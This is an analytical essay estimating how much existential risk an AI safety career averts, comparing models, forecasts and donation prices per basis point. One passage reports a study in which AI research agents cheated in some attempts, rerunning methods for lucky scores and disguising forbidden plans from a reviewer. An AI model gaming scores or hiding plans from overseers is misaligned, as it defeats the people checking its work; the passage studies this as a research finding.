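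A commenter also pointed out that AI safety was getting more public attention and would probably keep attracting people, so the current headcount understates how many will eventually work on the problem. If the field will reach 10,000 people whatever one student decides, the student adds one person to a field of 10,000, which is worth 1.7 microdooms. Joining early helps only if early work does something later work cannot, such as training the people who arrive next.

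That possibility should be taken seriously because experienced people are scarce. Technical research fellowships are on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, many of them junior, and there are too few senior researchers to mentor them. A formula that adds one to a headcount gives the same value to a mentor who makes five juniors productive as to a junior who needs mentoring. It also assumes that a new researcher adds work, when they may only take a supervisor's time from somebody else. Multiplying by the Penn student's 30% chance that the work would not have happened anyway reduces 8.7 microdooms to 2.6.

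### From a career to a year

The cost of a basis point depends on career length nearly as much as on headcount. The table shows microdooms per researcher-year for a full working life, for seven years (the top of NunoSempere's range) and for the Penn student's 3.6 years. The brackets give the cost of a basis point at $150,000 per researcher-year.

| People in the field | 40-year career | 7-year career | 3.6-year career |
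|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.2 ($12 million) | 7.1 ($2.1 million) | 14 ($1.1 million) |
| 1,100 | 0.39 ($38 million) | 2.3 ($6.6 million) | 4.4 ($3.4 million) |
| 2,000 | 0.22 ($69 million) | 1.2 ($12 million) | 2.4 ($6.2 million) |

In the table, shorter careers avert more risk per year of work. This result is suspect. It arises because the formula counts people, so someone who works for 3.6 years before the outcome is settled has the same total effect as someone who works for 40. The Penn student's model counts accumulated years of research instead, so a shorter career has a proportionally smaller total effect, and the effect per year stays about the same.

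Counting years of work also explains most of the gap between the two models. With a starting risk of 25%, the Penn student's 5% relative cut per doubling is 1.25 percentage points, close to the logarithmic model's 1.2. But their values for a career differ about 80-fold, at 49.6 microdooms in the logarithmic model and 0.6 in the Penn student's. A factor of about 25 comes from the share of a doubling that one person supplies, which is 0.41% when one person joins 350 in the logarithmic model and 0.016% in the Penn student's. The remaining factor of about three comes from the Penn student's 30% chance of making a difference, which the logarithmic model leaves out.

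I expect the accumulated-years version to be more accurate for research whose results last, such as a proof or a training method that others can use.

 The headcount version suits work that somebody has to keep doing, such as testing each new system before its release.

A commenter on the post doubted that anybody should take such figures literally, citing a 2011 GiveWell argument that an estimate built from guesses should be combined with a sceptical prior, a starting belief about how much good a typical project does. GiveWell also argued that most people who make this adjustment make it too small. For example, suppose the prior centres on one microdoom per career, the estimate is 8.7, and both are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale. The combined estimate is then their geometric mean, 2.9. The size of the adjustment depends on the prior, which is itself a guess.

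### When AI agents do the research

Measuring risk averted per researcher makes sense if the field is short of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers were the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They also reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

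In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and tried again after seeing the model's score on several safety benchmarks. The researchers used a separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement was real.

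The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark on all ten problems. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

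Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. Unlike the humans, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and a human researcher cost $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960 per problem, compared with up to $4,800 for the humans' time. The agents were about 37 times cheaper per hour but at most five times cheaper per problem, because they worked more hours. These figures exclude the agents' GPU time.

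The effect on the per-researcher figure depends on how agents enter the field. If every researcher gets the same number of agents, the logarithmic formula gives the same answer as before, because one more person in a field of 2,000 still adds one part in 2,000 to the total effort, even if everyone's output has grown tenfold. If agents work mostly on their own, they count as extra members of the field. Adding agents equivalent to 10,000 researchers to the 2,000 people would cut the risk averted by the next human from 8.7 microdooms to 1.4.

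Chen and colleagues have some evidence for the second case. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, so an additional person's idea made no detectable difference. Earlier people's ideas did help, since all the agents drew on published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run on flattery, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run per condition is weak evidence.

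For a funder, the price of research matters more than the number of people. If 2,000 agent-hours were as good as a researcher-year, $150,000 would buy about 19 researcher-years instead of one, and a basis point of risk reduction would at first cost a nineteenth as much. Diminishing returns would then erode this advantage. Once total effort had grown 19-fold, the next dollar would reduce risk no more than a dollar does now, though on the logarithmic curve the expansion would have removed about 5 points of risk.

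The assumption that an agent-hour is as good as a human hour holds, at most, for work that a benchmark can score. The study did not cover problems such as supervising systems on tasks that people cannot check. Suppose that half of the 20 points depend on measurable problems and half on hard-to-measure ones, and that each kind has 1,000 people and an ideal size of 50,000. The next person on either side averts 9.2 microdooms. If agents equal to 9,000 researchers join the measurable side, the next person there averts 0.9, while the next person on the other side still averts 9.2. A single figure for "an AI safety researcher" would hide this tenfold difference. If all the humans then moved to the hard-to-measure problems, the next person there would avert 4.6.

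Agents also need supervision, and the $4 an hour does not include its cost. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents reran the same method to get a lucky score, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

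Cheap agents also differ from a simple increase in headcount because they could speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes, while capabilities research gets quicker feedback. In the logarithmic formula, this uneven speedup would lower A, the amount of risk that even an ideal field could remove. If A fell from 20 points to 10, every figure in this family would halve, however many agents joined.

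## Careers measured in lives saved and donations matched

A student choosing between a research job and a well-paid job that would fund donations can't easily compare microdooms with a salary. Three authors have therefore converted the effect of an AI safety career into lives saved, years of life saved, or the donation to global health that would do as much good.

### Jordan Taylor's range of opinions

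Taylor's 2022 estimate is a table in which each column represents a different set of opinions about AI and the long-term future, with the most sceptical on the left. If there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that safety work could plausibly prevent, and the research community has the 10% chance of success that Taylor gave it, the field removes one percentage point of risk, or 10,000 microdooms. Divided among 1,000 researchers, that is 10 microdooms each, or 80,000 expected lives saved among people now alive.

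The figure changes in proportion to the number of people assumed to be working on the problem. Taylor's most optimistic column assumed that only 100 people would work on it over the next 20 years, which would make the figure 100 microdooms. A commenter pointed out that more than 100 people already worked on it in 2022, and Taylor agreed that the number was probably too low.

Taylor concluded that the work looks unimportant only under a combination of confident beliefs. The leftmost column represents someone who thinks that safety research will be well staffed, that it is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will almost certainly go extinct soon anyway. He thought the work was still worthwhile in every column except the first two, even for someone who gives no weight to future people.

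Most of the spread between columns comes from the number of future people, which can vary by more than 40 orders of magnitude, while a plausible headcount varies by two or three. Taylor argued that a reader who uses the second column could reject the work only by putting less than about 0.01% on every moral theory that values the existence of happy future people. How much that threshold matters depends on how long humanity lasts. With SoGive's smaller scenario of 10^14 future beings, a 0.01% credence adds 10 billion lives, slightly more than the present population. If risk instead stays at one in six per century, Thorstad's simple model gives an expected future of 75 billion people, and the same credence adds 7.5 million lives, about a thousandth of the present population.

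Another commenter objected that a very large expected value shouldn't lead anyone to choose alignment over biosecurity or AI policy, because the size of the future raises the value of all three. Taylor agreed. He had been comparing AI safety with an ordinary academic career and did not know how it ranked against other work on existential risk.

### From one life a year to one life every five minutes

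In April 2026, a writer on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, spent a couple of hours estimating how many years of life an hour of safety research saves. The writer planned low, median and high cases but dropped the high case when the calculator failed. That case assumed that everyone would live until the heat death of the universe while the population grew by 2% a year.

| | Low case | Median case |
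|---|---|---|
| Years of life left per person | 40 | about 60 |
| Time until extinction | 30 years | 10 years |
| Life-years lost in the extinction | 83 billion | about 500 billion |
| Chance that the field succeeds | 1% | 50% |
| Cut in risk if it succeeds | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Life-years saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |
| Life-years saved per year of work | about 40 | 1 million |

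The low case comes to about one life saved per year of work, and the median case to 25,000, or one for every five minutes of work. The writer valued a life at £2,500, so a researcher in the median case would have to donate £62.5 million a year to do as much good in another job.

Converting to microdooms removes the assumptions about lifespan and population growth. In the low case, a 1% chance of a 1% cut is 100 microdooms for the whole field, or 0.01 per researcher. In the median case, a 50% chance of a 5% cut is 25,000 microdooms, or 10 per researcher. At $150,000 per researcher-year, a basis point costs $30 billion in the low case and $7.5 million in the median case.

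Those conversions treat the cuts as absolute, because the calculation multiplies them directly by all the life-years that extinction would destroy and includes no starting risk. If the 5% is a relative cut, the calculation is right only if extinction is otherwise certain. A relative cut to a starting risk of 25% lowers the median case to 2.5 microdooms per researcher, and the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers it to 0.04. If the 5% is absolute, the calculation needs no correction, but it assumes the field can remove five percentage points of risk, which anyone who puts the total below 5% must reject.

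The low case is more informative than the median because it doesn't favour the research. The writer noted that its one life a year is slightly worse than the 1.2 lives a year someone could save by donating £3,000. If the starting risk is 25%, the low case falls to a quarter of a life a year, which a donor could match with about £625.

A commenter suspected that most safety researchers work on product safety, which may do little to reduce extinction risk. The writer replied that anyone who thinks only 200 people do worthwhile work can adjust the headcount. If the field's total effect stays the same, that adjustment raises the estimate per person for the 200 but not for a newcomer who might end up in either group, because the average over all researchers doesn't change.

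### Hassan's $5 million a year

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* is by Hazem Hassan, the Penn student whose inputs imply about 0.018 microdooms per career. His alternative was to start a company and give away the proceeds, so he estimated how much he would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as he would by working on AI safety. His estimate was $5.1 million a year.

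He first estimated the number of people at stake. About 3.3 billion people are born per generation, and he assumed a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The expected number of future births is then 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion. He halved this because he gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Adding the 8 billion people now alive gives about 90 billion.

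He then reduced the value of the donations, because a child saved from malaria in 2031 may not gain a full life from it:

- If advanced AI has arrived and gone well (28.5%), it would soon have eliminated malaria anyway, and the donation keeps 10% of its value.
- If AI has caused a catastrophe (0.2%), the child gains about two years instead of 58, or 3% of the value.
- If advanced AI hasn't arrived (71.3%), the donation keeps all its value.

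The weighted average is 74%, which raises the effective cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400.

Hassan's published inputs don't reproduce his published total. Multiplying 0.0184 microdooms by 90 billion people gives about 1,650 lives, which would cost $6.6 million to save at $4,000 each. Hassan reports $13.6 million, about twice as much. The 74% discount can't explain the difference, because he applies it afterwards. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 gives $18.4 million, and spreading that over 3.6 years gives his $5.1 million a year.

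A likely explanation is that the spreadsheet leaves out the 50% chance of permanence in one place. Using all 165 billion future people gives $12.7 million, and rounding in the other inputs could account for the rest of the difference. If the spreadsheet does omit that 50% chance, his own assumptions give about $2.5 million a year.

One of his sensitivity tests also looks wrong. He writes that lowering the effect of research from 5% to 3% per doubling reduces the result to $1 million a year. The result is proportional to that input, so it should fall to about $3 million, or to $1.5 million if he also used the superforecasters' risk. He also says that the field might reduce AI risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, depending on how well research works, but the larger reduction is impossible with a starting risk of 0.75%.

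### Donating to AI safety instead

Some readers asked why Hassan compared research with GiveWell rather than with donations to AI safety. He replied that he wanted to persuade people who already cared about global health but doubted the danger from AI. The comparison suits that purpose, but it is less useful to somebody deciding whether to work in the field or fund it.

His own inputs give a more reliable answer. In his model, the career contributes 1.7 average researcher-years. At $150,000 each, a donor could fund the same amount of work for $255,000, or $71,000 a year over the 3.6 years. This assumes that 30% of the funded work would not have happened otherwise, the same share as for the career. If none of it would have happened otherwise, $21,000 a year would be enough.

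The starting risk, the effect per doubling and the number of people at stake cancel in this comparison because they scale the value of the career and the donation equally. The result depends on salary, the newcomer's productivity and how replaceable each would be, and a student can learn something about all of these.

One reader had assumed that donating about $50,000, a researcher's salary, was as good as doing the research, and took Hassan's post as a reason to do the research instead. Another reader pointed out that the post compared research with donations to GiveWell. The first reader's original assumption was much closer to what the model implies.

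### Where the risk figure comes from

Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe happens before AI becomes advanced enough to do so. The eleven members who answered gave forecasts from 3% to 91.5%, all above Hassan's mistaken 0.75%.

To combine the forecasts, the group removed the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 5% is odds of about 0.053. The geometric mean of those two odds is 0.23, or a probability of 19%, while a simple average of 50% and 5% would be 27.5%. The method therefore gives a single high forecast less influence than averaging the probabilities would.

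Samotsvety also tried to check for bias, since some of its strong forecasters had joined through social connections to effective altruism. The five of the eleven who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining had a combined forecast of 14%. If the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts here as well, that figure comes from only three people. The 25% comes from nine, most of whom had read the same report on power-seeking AI, and they had discussed it together over several weeks.

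The forecasts that Hassan considered also describe different events. The tournament's superforecasters and domain experts forecast extinction, while Samotsvety forecast a takeover, which might leave many people alive. In answer to a separate question, Samotsvety's members gave a 38% chance of any existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

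The table shows what each forecast implies if Hassan's other inputs stay the same. The last column uses the $2.5 million that his inputs support, so his spreadsheet would give values about twice as large.

| Source of the forecast | Risk | Microdooms per career | Matching GiveWell donation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.009 | $1.3 million |
| Hassan's default | 0.75% | 0.018 | $2.5 million |
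| Domain experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.07 | $10 million |
| Median of 2,778 AI researchers | 5% | 0.12 | $17 million |
| Samotsvety, members new to effective altruism | 14% | 0.34 | $46 million |
| Samotsvety, all members | 25% | 0.61 | $83 million |

Correcting the risk from 0.75% to 25% raises Hassan's published $5.1 million a year to about $170 million. The Samotsvety member who reported the error in May 2026 said the group's current forecasts would probably also be close to 25%. Hassan couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from, and thought he had probably failed to check it while using Claude to find sources. He left the article unchanged, warned that other numbers in it were likely to be wrong, and advised readers to enter their own inputs in the calculator. The member was less worried because their own independent estimate had come out close to the spreadsheet's result with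 the corrected figures, although they hadn't checked all the sources.

The error arguably made Hassan's estimate too cautious, since every other forecast in the table except the superforecasters' is higher. But all these forecasts are judgements about an event with no precedent. The superforecasters' and Samotsvety's figures date from 2022, so neither group had seen any of the AI systems of the past three years.

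### When the career ends

Hassan's 3.6-year career ends when AGI arrives, which he put at about 2033. He cited a Samotsvety forecast that he dated to January 2026, but it is from January 2023, and the Samotsvety member who corrected him considered it outdated.

The date still fits one current forecast. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system, and Hassan's career runs from May 2029 to the end of 2032. But *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

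A later date gives the student more time to become productive. Hassan counts a researcher's first two years at 30% of the field's average output, the next two at 70%, and later years at 80%, so a career lasting until 2047 would contribute 13.2 average researcher-years instead of 1.7. But other researchers would also have longer to work. If the field kept growing at the 21% a year that Hassan cites for its technical side, it would accumulate about 340,000 researcher-years by then, compared with the 15,000 he assumes. The longer career would be a smaller share of the field's research and would avert about a third as much risk as the shorter one. If the field stopped growing soon, it would avert several times as much.

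### What 5% per doubling implies

Hassan described his inputs as very conservative, but the 5% relative cut per doubling of research is less cautious than it looks. If every doubling removes the same fraction x of the remaining risk, then after k doublings the share of the original risk that remains is

**(1 − x)^k**

Growing from one researcher-year to 15,000 takes 13.9 doublings. If each doubling cuts the remaining risk by 5%, then 0.95^13.9, or 49%, of the risk is left, so the field's work would have halved it. At 10%, the upper figure in the original forum comment, the work would have removed 77% of the risk. Even at 3%, which Hassan calls very sceptical, it would have removed about a third.

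These totals are far above NunoSempere's guess that the AI safety community has reduced risk by 0.01% to 2%. If the risk is 25% now and the field has already removed two percentage points, the effect per doubling is about 0.55%. Replacing 5% with 0.55% divides Hassan's results by about nine. His estimate falls from $83 million a year to $9 million with the corrected risk, and from $2.5 million to about $280,000 with his default.

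The commenter who proposed the rule claimed only that each doubling makes a constant cut over some range of effort. The first few researchers may have achieved very little because nobody could yet experiment on systems like the dangerous ones. If only the doublings after the first 100 researcher-years count, a 5% cut per doubling removes 31% of the risk. Research on current systems could also be worth more than the earlier work, in which case a small past effect wouldn't imply a small future one. Both possibilities make 5% easier to defend, but it still isn't a cautious assumption.

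### Karnofsky's objection

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues for a sceptical prior. He criticises people who choose where to give by multiplying rough guesses in an explicit formula. He objects that such a formula leaves out what the donor knew beforehand, mainly that few projects do enormous amounts of good. He doesn't object to maximising expected value itself.

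On a logarithmic scale, where errors are factors such as threefold or tenfold, the adjustment for the prior is

**adjusted value = prior^(1 − w) × estimate^w**

The weight w is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the variance of the estimate's error. It is near 1 for a precise estimate and near 0 for a very rough one. The blog post *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011) illustrates this with two risks. Astronomers can establish the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth this century, so a donor should use their figure almost unchanged. A subjective guess that some future technology will destroy the world should barely move the donor from the prior.

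The shape of the prior also matters. Karnofsky used bell curves on an ordinary scale, where a very large claim can count for less than a modest one. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 1, and the error in each estimate is as large as the estimate. An estimate of 1 then adjusts to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, a larger estimate always leads to a larger adjusted value if the weight given to the estimate stays the same. Karnofsky maintained that his argument didn't depend on the bell curve, but the fall in adjusted value as estimates grow does depend on it.

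Choosing the career with the highest estimated value adds a further bias, known as the optimizer's curse, because the top estimate probably owes part of its lead to error. Suppose ten careers are equally good and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will then typically be about 35 times the true value. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises the usual remedies, including Karnofsky's.

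### Testing the low-end reply

Hassan and Taylor both answer the objection by using inputs they considered pessimistic, and the work still came out far ahead of the alternative. Hassan took the method from William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, which recommends estimating a lower bound when the exact value can't be determined. Hassan argues that rejecting AI safety would require holding several sceptical views at once, which he considers overconfident.

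Donations can match the career even without extreme assumptions, though. If we use the superforecasters' 0.38% risk and Hassan's own sceptical option of 3% per doubling, lower the chance that the work would not have happened otherwise from 30% to 10%, and count only people now alive, the career averts 0.0019 microdooms and saves about 15 lives. That is worth $22,000 a year in donations, or about $46,000 using the higher total in his spreadsheet. A successful entrepreneur, or even a well-paid employee, could give that much. Many people hold all four views, since those who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction are often sceptical of the research too.

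Karnofsky's adjustment is a second test. This illustration assumes that the prior for a career intended to do good is a donation of $10,000 a year. In the middle column below, the estimate and the prior have equal weight. In the right-hand column, the estimate has a weight of one-tenth, which is correct if its typical error is three times the spread of the prior.

| Unadjusted estimate per year | Estimate has half the weight | Estimate has a tenth of the weight |
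|---|---|---|
| $22,000 (all four sceptical views) | $15,000 | $11,000 |
| $2.5 million (Hassan's inputs) | $158,000 | $17,000 |
| $83 million (25% risk) | $910,000 | $25,000 |

Correcting the risk from 0.75% to 25% multiplies the unadjusted estimate by 33 but raises the figures in the last column by less than half. Pessimistic inputs lower an estimate without making it more precise, so replying that the inputs are low-end doesn't address how much weight the estimate deserves. Someone who could donate $50,000 a year should prefer the research in two of the three rows if the estimate deserves half the weight, and in none of them if it deserves a tenth.

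The adjusted figures in this test, however, are closer to medians than to expected values. Expected values would favour the research more because they include the small chance that it is enormously useful, and Taylor thought most of the value lay there. If the work has either the effect that Hassan's inputs imply or none at all, somebody who could donate $50,000 a year should still prefer the research to donating unless they are 98% sure that it has no effect, or 99.94% sure if the risk is 25%. This leaves out the chance that the work does harm. Few people could justify that much confidence, so this is a good reply to a sceptic who merely thinks that safety research will probably fail. It is a much weaker reply to one who doubts that the amount at stake, or the share of it that one person can affect, is close to the assumed size.

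A student who already gives to AI safety can avoid most of this dispute. The same prior applies to research they would do and research they would fund, so scepticism lowers the estimated value of both by about the same amount, and the figure of $71,000 a year hardly changes.

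## What people say they would pay for a basis point

In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars their movement should be willing to spend to remove 0.01% of existential risk. Later writers have taken many of their prices from the replies to his post, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*.

Zhang wanted a number that organisations could use to choose between causes. If a basis point is worth X dollars, the size of a risk limits how much is worth spending to reduce it. Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so eliminating it is worth 1% of X. He puts the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, or ten basis points, so eliminating it is worth 10X. At $100 million per basis point, the limits are $1 million for asteroids and $1 billion for climate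 change.

Zhang asked about money from a funder like Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that shares the movement's aims and isn't short of cash. He explained in the comments that he meant a fall in risk such as from 3% to 2.99% over the next 100 years.

One commenter suggested simplifying the question to how much a funder should pay to deflect an asteroid that nobody else will notice in time and that has a 0.01% chance of hitting Earth and killing everyone. This avoids having to decide how bad a permanent dictatorship is. It also involves a slightly smaller reduction in total risk. If all other risks add up to one in six, deflecting the asteroid lowers the total by only 0.83 basis points, because in one case in six something else would have ended humanity anyway. Zhang kept his wording because he doubted that a change would affect the answers much. He was probably right, since the answers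 differ by factors of thousands.

### Zhang's tiers

Zhang gave his own answer as a set of prices, which he called "very fragile thoughts".

| Cost of one basis point | What Zhang would do |
|---|---|
| About $100 million | Fund it |
| About $300 million | Lean towards funding it if it is urgent, and otherwise do more research first |
| About $1 billion | Lean weakly against funding it now, but pay for research and early-stage work |
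| Far above $10 billion | Refuse, and lean weakly against researching it in depth |

He would pay for research at $1 billion because more money might arrive later, and projects that look too expensive today could then be worth funding. Governments and billionaires outside the movement might also pay for a project whose case is simple and clear. He made an exception to the last tier for very large and certain projects. He thought a guaranteed plan to solve AI risk for $100 trillion would be worth researching, though not worth the movement's own money. If AI risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, that plan would cost $100 billion per basis point.

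The $100 million applies only to projects with "resilient" estimates, meaning ones that further research is unlikely to overturn. Somebody asked whether Zhang would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, which is the same rate. He said yes in principle, but doubted that anyone could reliably estimate so small an effect. He also pointed out that the time grantmakers spend finding and checking a grant is expensive at that scale.

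When another member asked how he had got these numbers, Zhang said he knew of at least one project that people had gone from rejecting to accepting over the previous few years, without much new evidence. He worked backwards from that project's cost-effectiveness to a price. He then raised the price twice, because he suspected he was too optimistic about how much risk the project would remove and because he expected the movement to have more money than the price implied. He declined to name the project.

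The $100 million figure rests on one unnamed project and Zhang's sense of how funders' attitudes had changed. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to reduce existential risk, gave him similar figures in conversation. A friend divided all the movement's funds by the remaining risk, adjusted for diminishing returns, and got a slightly lower price. Zhang didn't give the friend's inputs, but another member put the movement's funds at about $50 billion. Divided by Ord's one-in-six risk, that is $30 million per basis point before the adjustment.

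One reader suggested starting from what the field had already achieved, and said they would have been at least twice as worried about AI if the roughly 100 people then researching existential risk had never done their work. If the current risk is Ord's 10%, this implies that those people removed at least 1,000 basis points, or ten each. Even if each career cost $6 million, a basis point would have cost $600,000, less than a hundredth of Zhang's lowest tier. But this is an average that includes the founding of the field. The reader also asked how many of those people would have done the work without the movement's money, and nobody had an answer.

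### Zhang's warning

In September 2022 Zhang added a note to his answer saying that the estimates were off the cuff and that there were good arguments for higher or lower numbers. He thought people with little time could reasonably use them as rough figures, because others had independently reached similar numbers. But he worried that basing large decisions and further writing on them would cause an information cascade, in which people copy an early guess and later readers mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

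He had come to think that averting existential risk probably costs more than he had first guessed. That would not necessarily justify paying more, because he also thought overspending on a marginal project does more harm than underspending.

NunoSempere mentions a private document in which Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's figure to put a price on everything the movement does. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) uses Zhang's proposal for a fund that would aim to remove 0.01% of existential risk for $100 million to $1 billion. It divides this by the 800,000 expected deaths in a basis point and gets $125 to $1,250 per life saved, compared with $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. But $100 million to $1 billion is what the proposed fund would be willing to pay, so the result is a cost per life saved only if the fund can find projects at those prices.

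Lifland also estimated the cost without relying on Zhang. Several years earlier, 80,000 Hours had estimated that another $100 million a year could cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1% was relative. If the starting risk is 10%, $3 billion then buys a reduction of ten basis points, at $300 million each. If 80,000 Hours meant one percentage point, each basis point would cost $30 million. The $300 million figure is within Zhang's range, but it is also a rough guess.

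### Answers that start from the movement's budget

Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion per basis point, and probably more for the next dollar spent. He thought the projects the movement was already funding were definitely cheaper than that. But he saw very little hope of expanding them drastically without making them less effective, and money was plentiful compared with the movement's other needs. His estimate therefore applies to the additional projects that a rich funder would have to turn to.

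Zach Stein-Perlman first guessed that $50 million could buy a basis point of risk reduction if spent well on a mix of AI safety research, governance research and movement building. He doubled this to $100 million for typical spending, since funders don't spend all their money that well. He then considered the reverse trade and said he would "absolutely" not take $100 million away from organisations working on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point. He settled on $50 million of typical funding, or $25 million of well-spent funding, as the amount he wouldn't feel great about trading for a basis point in either direction.

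Stein-Perlman suspected that other people, like him at first, had answered too high because they named a sum they felt comfortable saying could buy a basis point. A cautious person would name a large sum. A price should be the sum at which someone is indifferent between the money and the basis point. Zhang shared Stein-Perlman's preference for taking money from Open Philanthropy's reserves rather than from working organisations, and thought this probably meant something. One explanation is that people value money in reserve less than the same money in use, perhaps because they expect the reserves to go to worse projects.

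Simon Skade guessed how much more likely an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years would be if the movement lost part of its $50 billion. The first two columns below give his guesses, and the last gives the implied price per basis point for each successive portion of the money.

| Money lost | Chance of catastrophe | Price per basis point in this slice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
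| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

A movement that lost $2 billion would give up its least effective projects, so the first slice contains the most expensive basis points. Skade took the price for that slice, $154 million per basis point, as his answer. He would fund anything cheaper, which he suspected included most of what the movement already funded. The average over the whole $50 billion is $71 million per basis point. The method makes people consider the next dollar instead of the average one, but every number in it is a guess. If Skade had guessed a risk of 10.26% instead of 10.13% after the first loss, his price would have halved.

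### Answers that start from the cost of saving a life

A member called Khorton calculated that, with 7 billion people alive and $5,000 a life, a basis point of extinction risk comes to $3.5 billion. SoGive later did the same calculation with its own standard.

Zhang agreed with the sum but gave reasons the price could be higher or lower. It would be higher if the death of all 8 billion people were much more than twice as bad as the death of 4 billion, which he thought possible. It would be lower for projects that would save far fewer of the people now alive, such as work on helping civilisation recover from a collapse, or anything that takes more than 20 years to pay off. He also noted that the movement had much less money than the price implied. Paying $3.5 billion for each basis point of Ord's one-in-six risk would cost $5.8 trillion.

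William Kiely derived a price from a claim by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had written that he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as the movement's global health fund. Kiely assumed that $4,250 given to global health saves one life, so the same sum given to the Long-Term Future Fund saves 10 to 100. He also assumed that those lives are saved only by preventing extinction this century. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so it would cost between $34 million and $340 million.

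Kiely called this "a wrong method" because it starts from the conclusion. His calculation is nearly the same as Khorton's, divided by 10 or 100, so it adds only Todd's expectation. Kiely also pointed out that the true cost would be higher if Todd's figure included the value of future generations or of preventing smaller disasters. For example, if half of the fund's advantage came from future generations, the fund would save half as many present lives per dollar as Kiely assumed, and each basis point would cost twice as much.

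NunoSempere counted future people as well, at a discount. He assumed a constant population N, a willingness to pay X, and a discount rate d per year, which gives

**price of a basis point = 0.0001 × N × X ÷ d**

The discount d can represent either the donor caring less about later people or an unavoidable yearly risk of human extinction. In the second case the formula is Thorstad's v/r with years in place of centuries. The result depends heavily on d.

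| Population | Willingness to pay | Discount per year | Price of a basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | $70 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | $333 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | $100 trillion |

The last row is for a planner in charge of the whole world, who cares almost as much about people in a thousand years as about people now.

The $70 billion is 20 times Khorton's figure because the formula counts $5,000 for every person in every year, while Khorton counts it once per person. But $5,000 is about what it costs to save a whole life. If a saved life lasts another 50 years, a year of life costs about $100, and the $70 billion falls to $1.4 billion. That is less than Khorton's figure because a 5% discount rate makes the entire future worth about 20 years at full value, fewer than the 50 years in a saved life.

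NunoSempere saw a different problem, that each reduction is worth less the more risk remains afterwards. Another member objected that nobody should expect the population to stay constant. NunoSempere agreed that it might not, but thought the assumption made the value of the future too low. On reflection, he decided that his prices were upper bounds that would rarely matter in practice, because cheaper ways of reducing risk probably exist, and that the number worth estimating was what those would cost.

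### Three questions in one thread

NunoSempere's headphones example illustrates this. The $6,000 he would have paid for a good pair corresponds to Khorton's price, and the $500 in the shop corresponds to the price Skade was trying to find. NunoSempere's three questions lead to very different prices for the same basis point.

| Question | Price of a basis point |
|---|---|
| What are the lives worth to the people living them? | $1.6 trillion, for 8 billion people with 40 years left at $50,000 a year |
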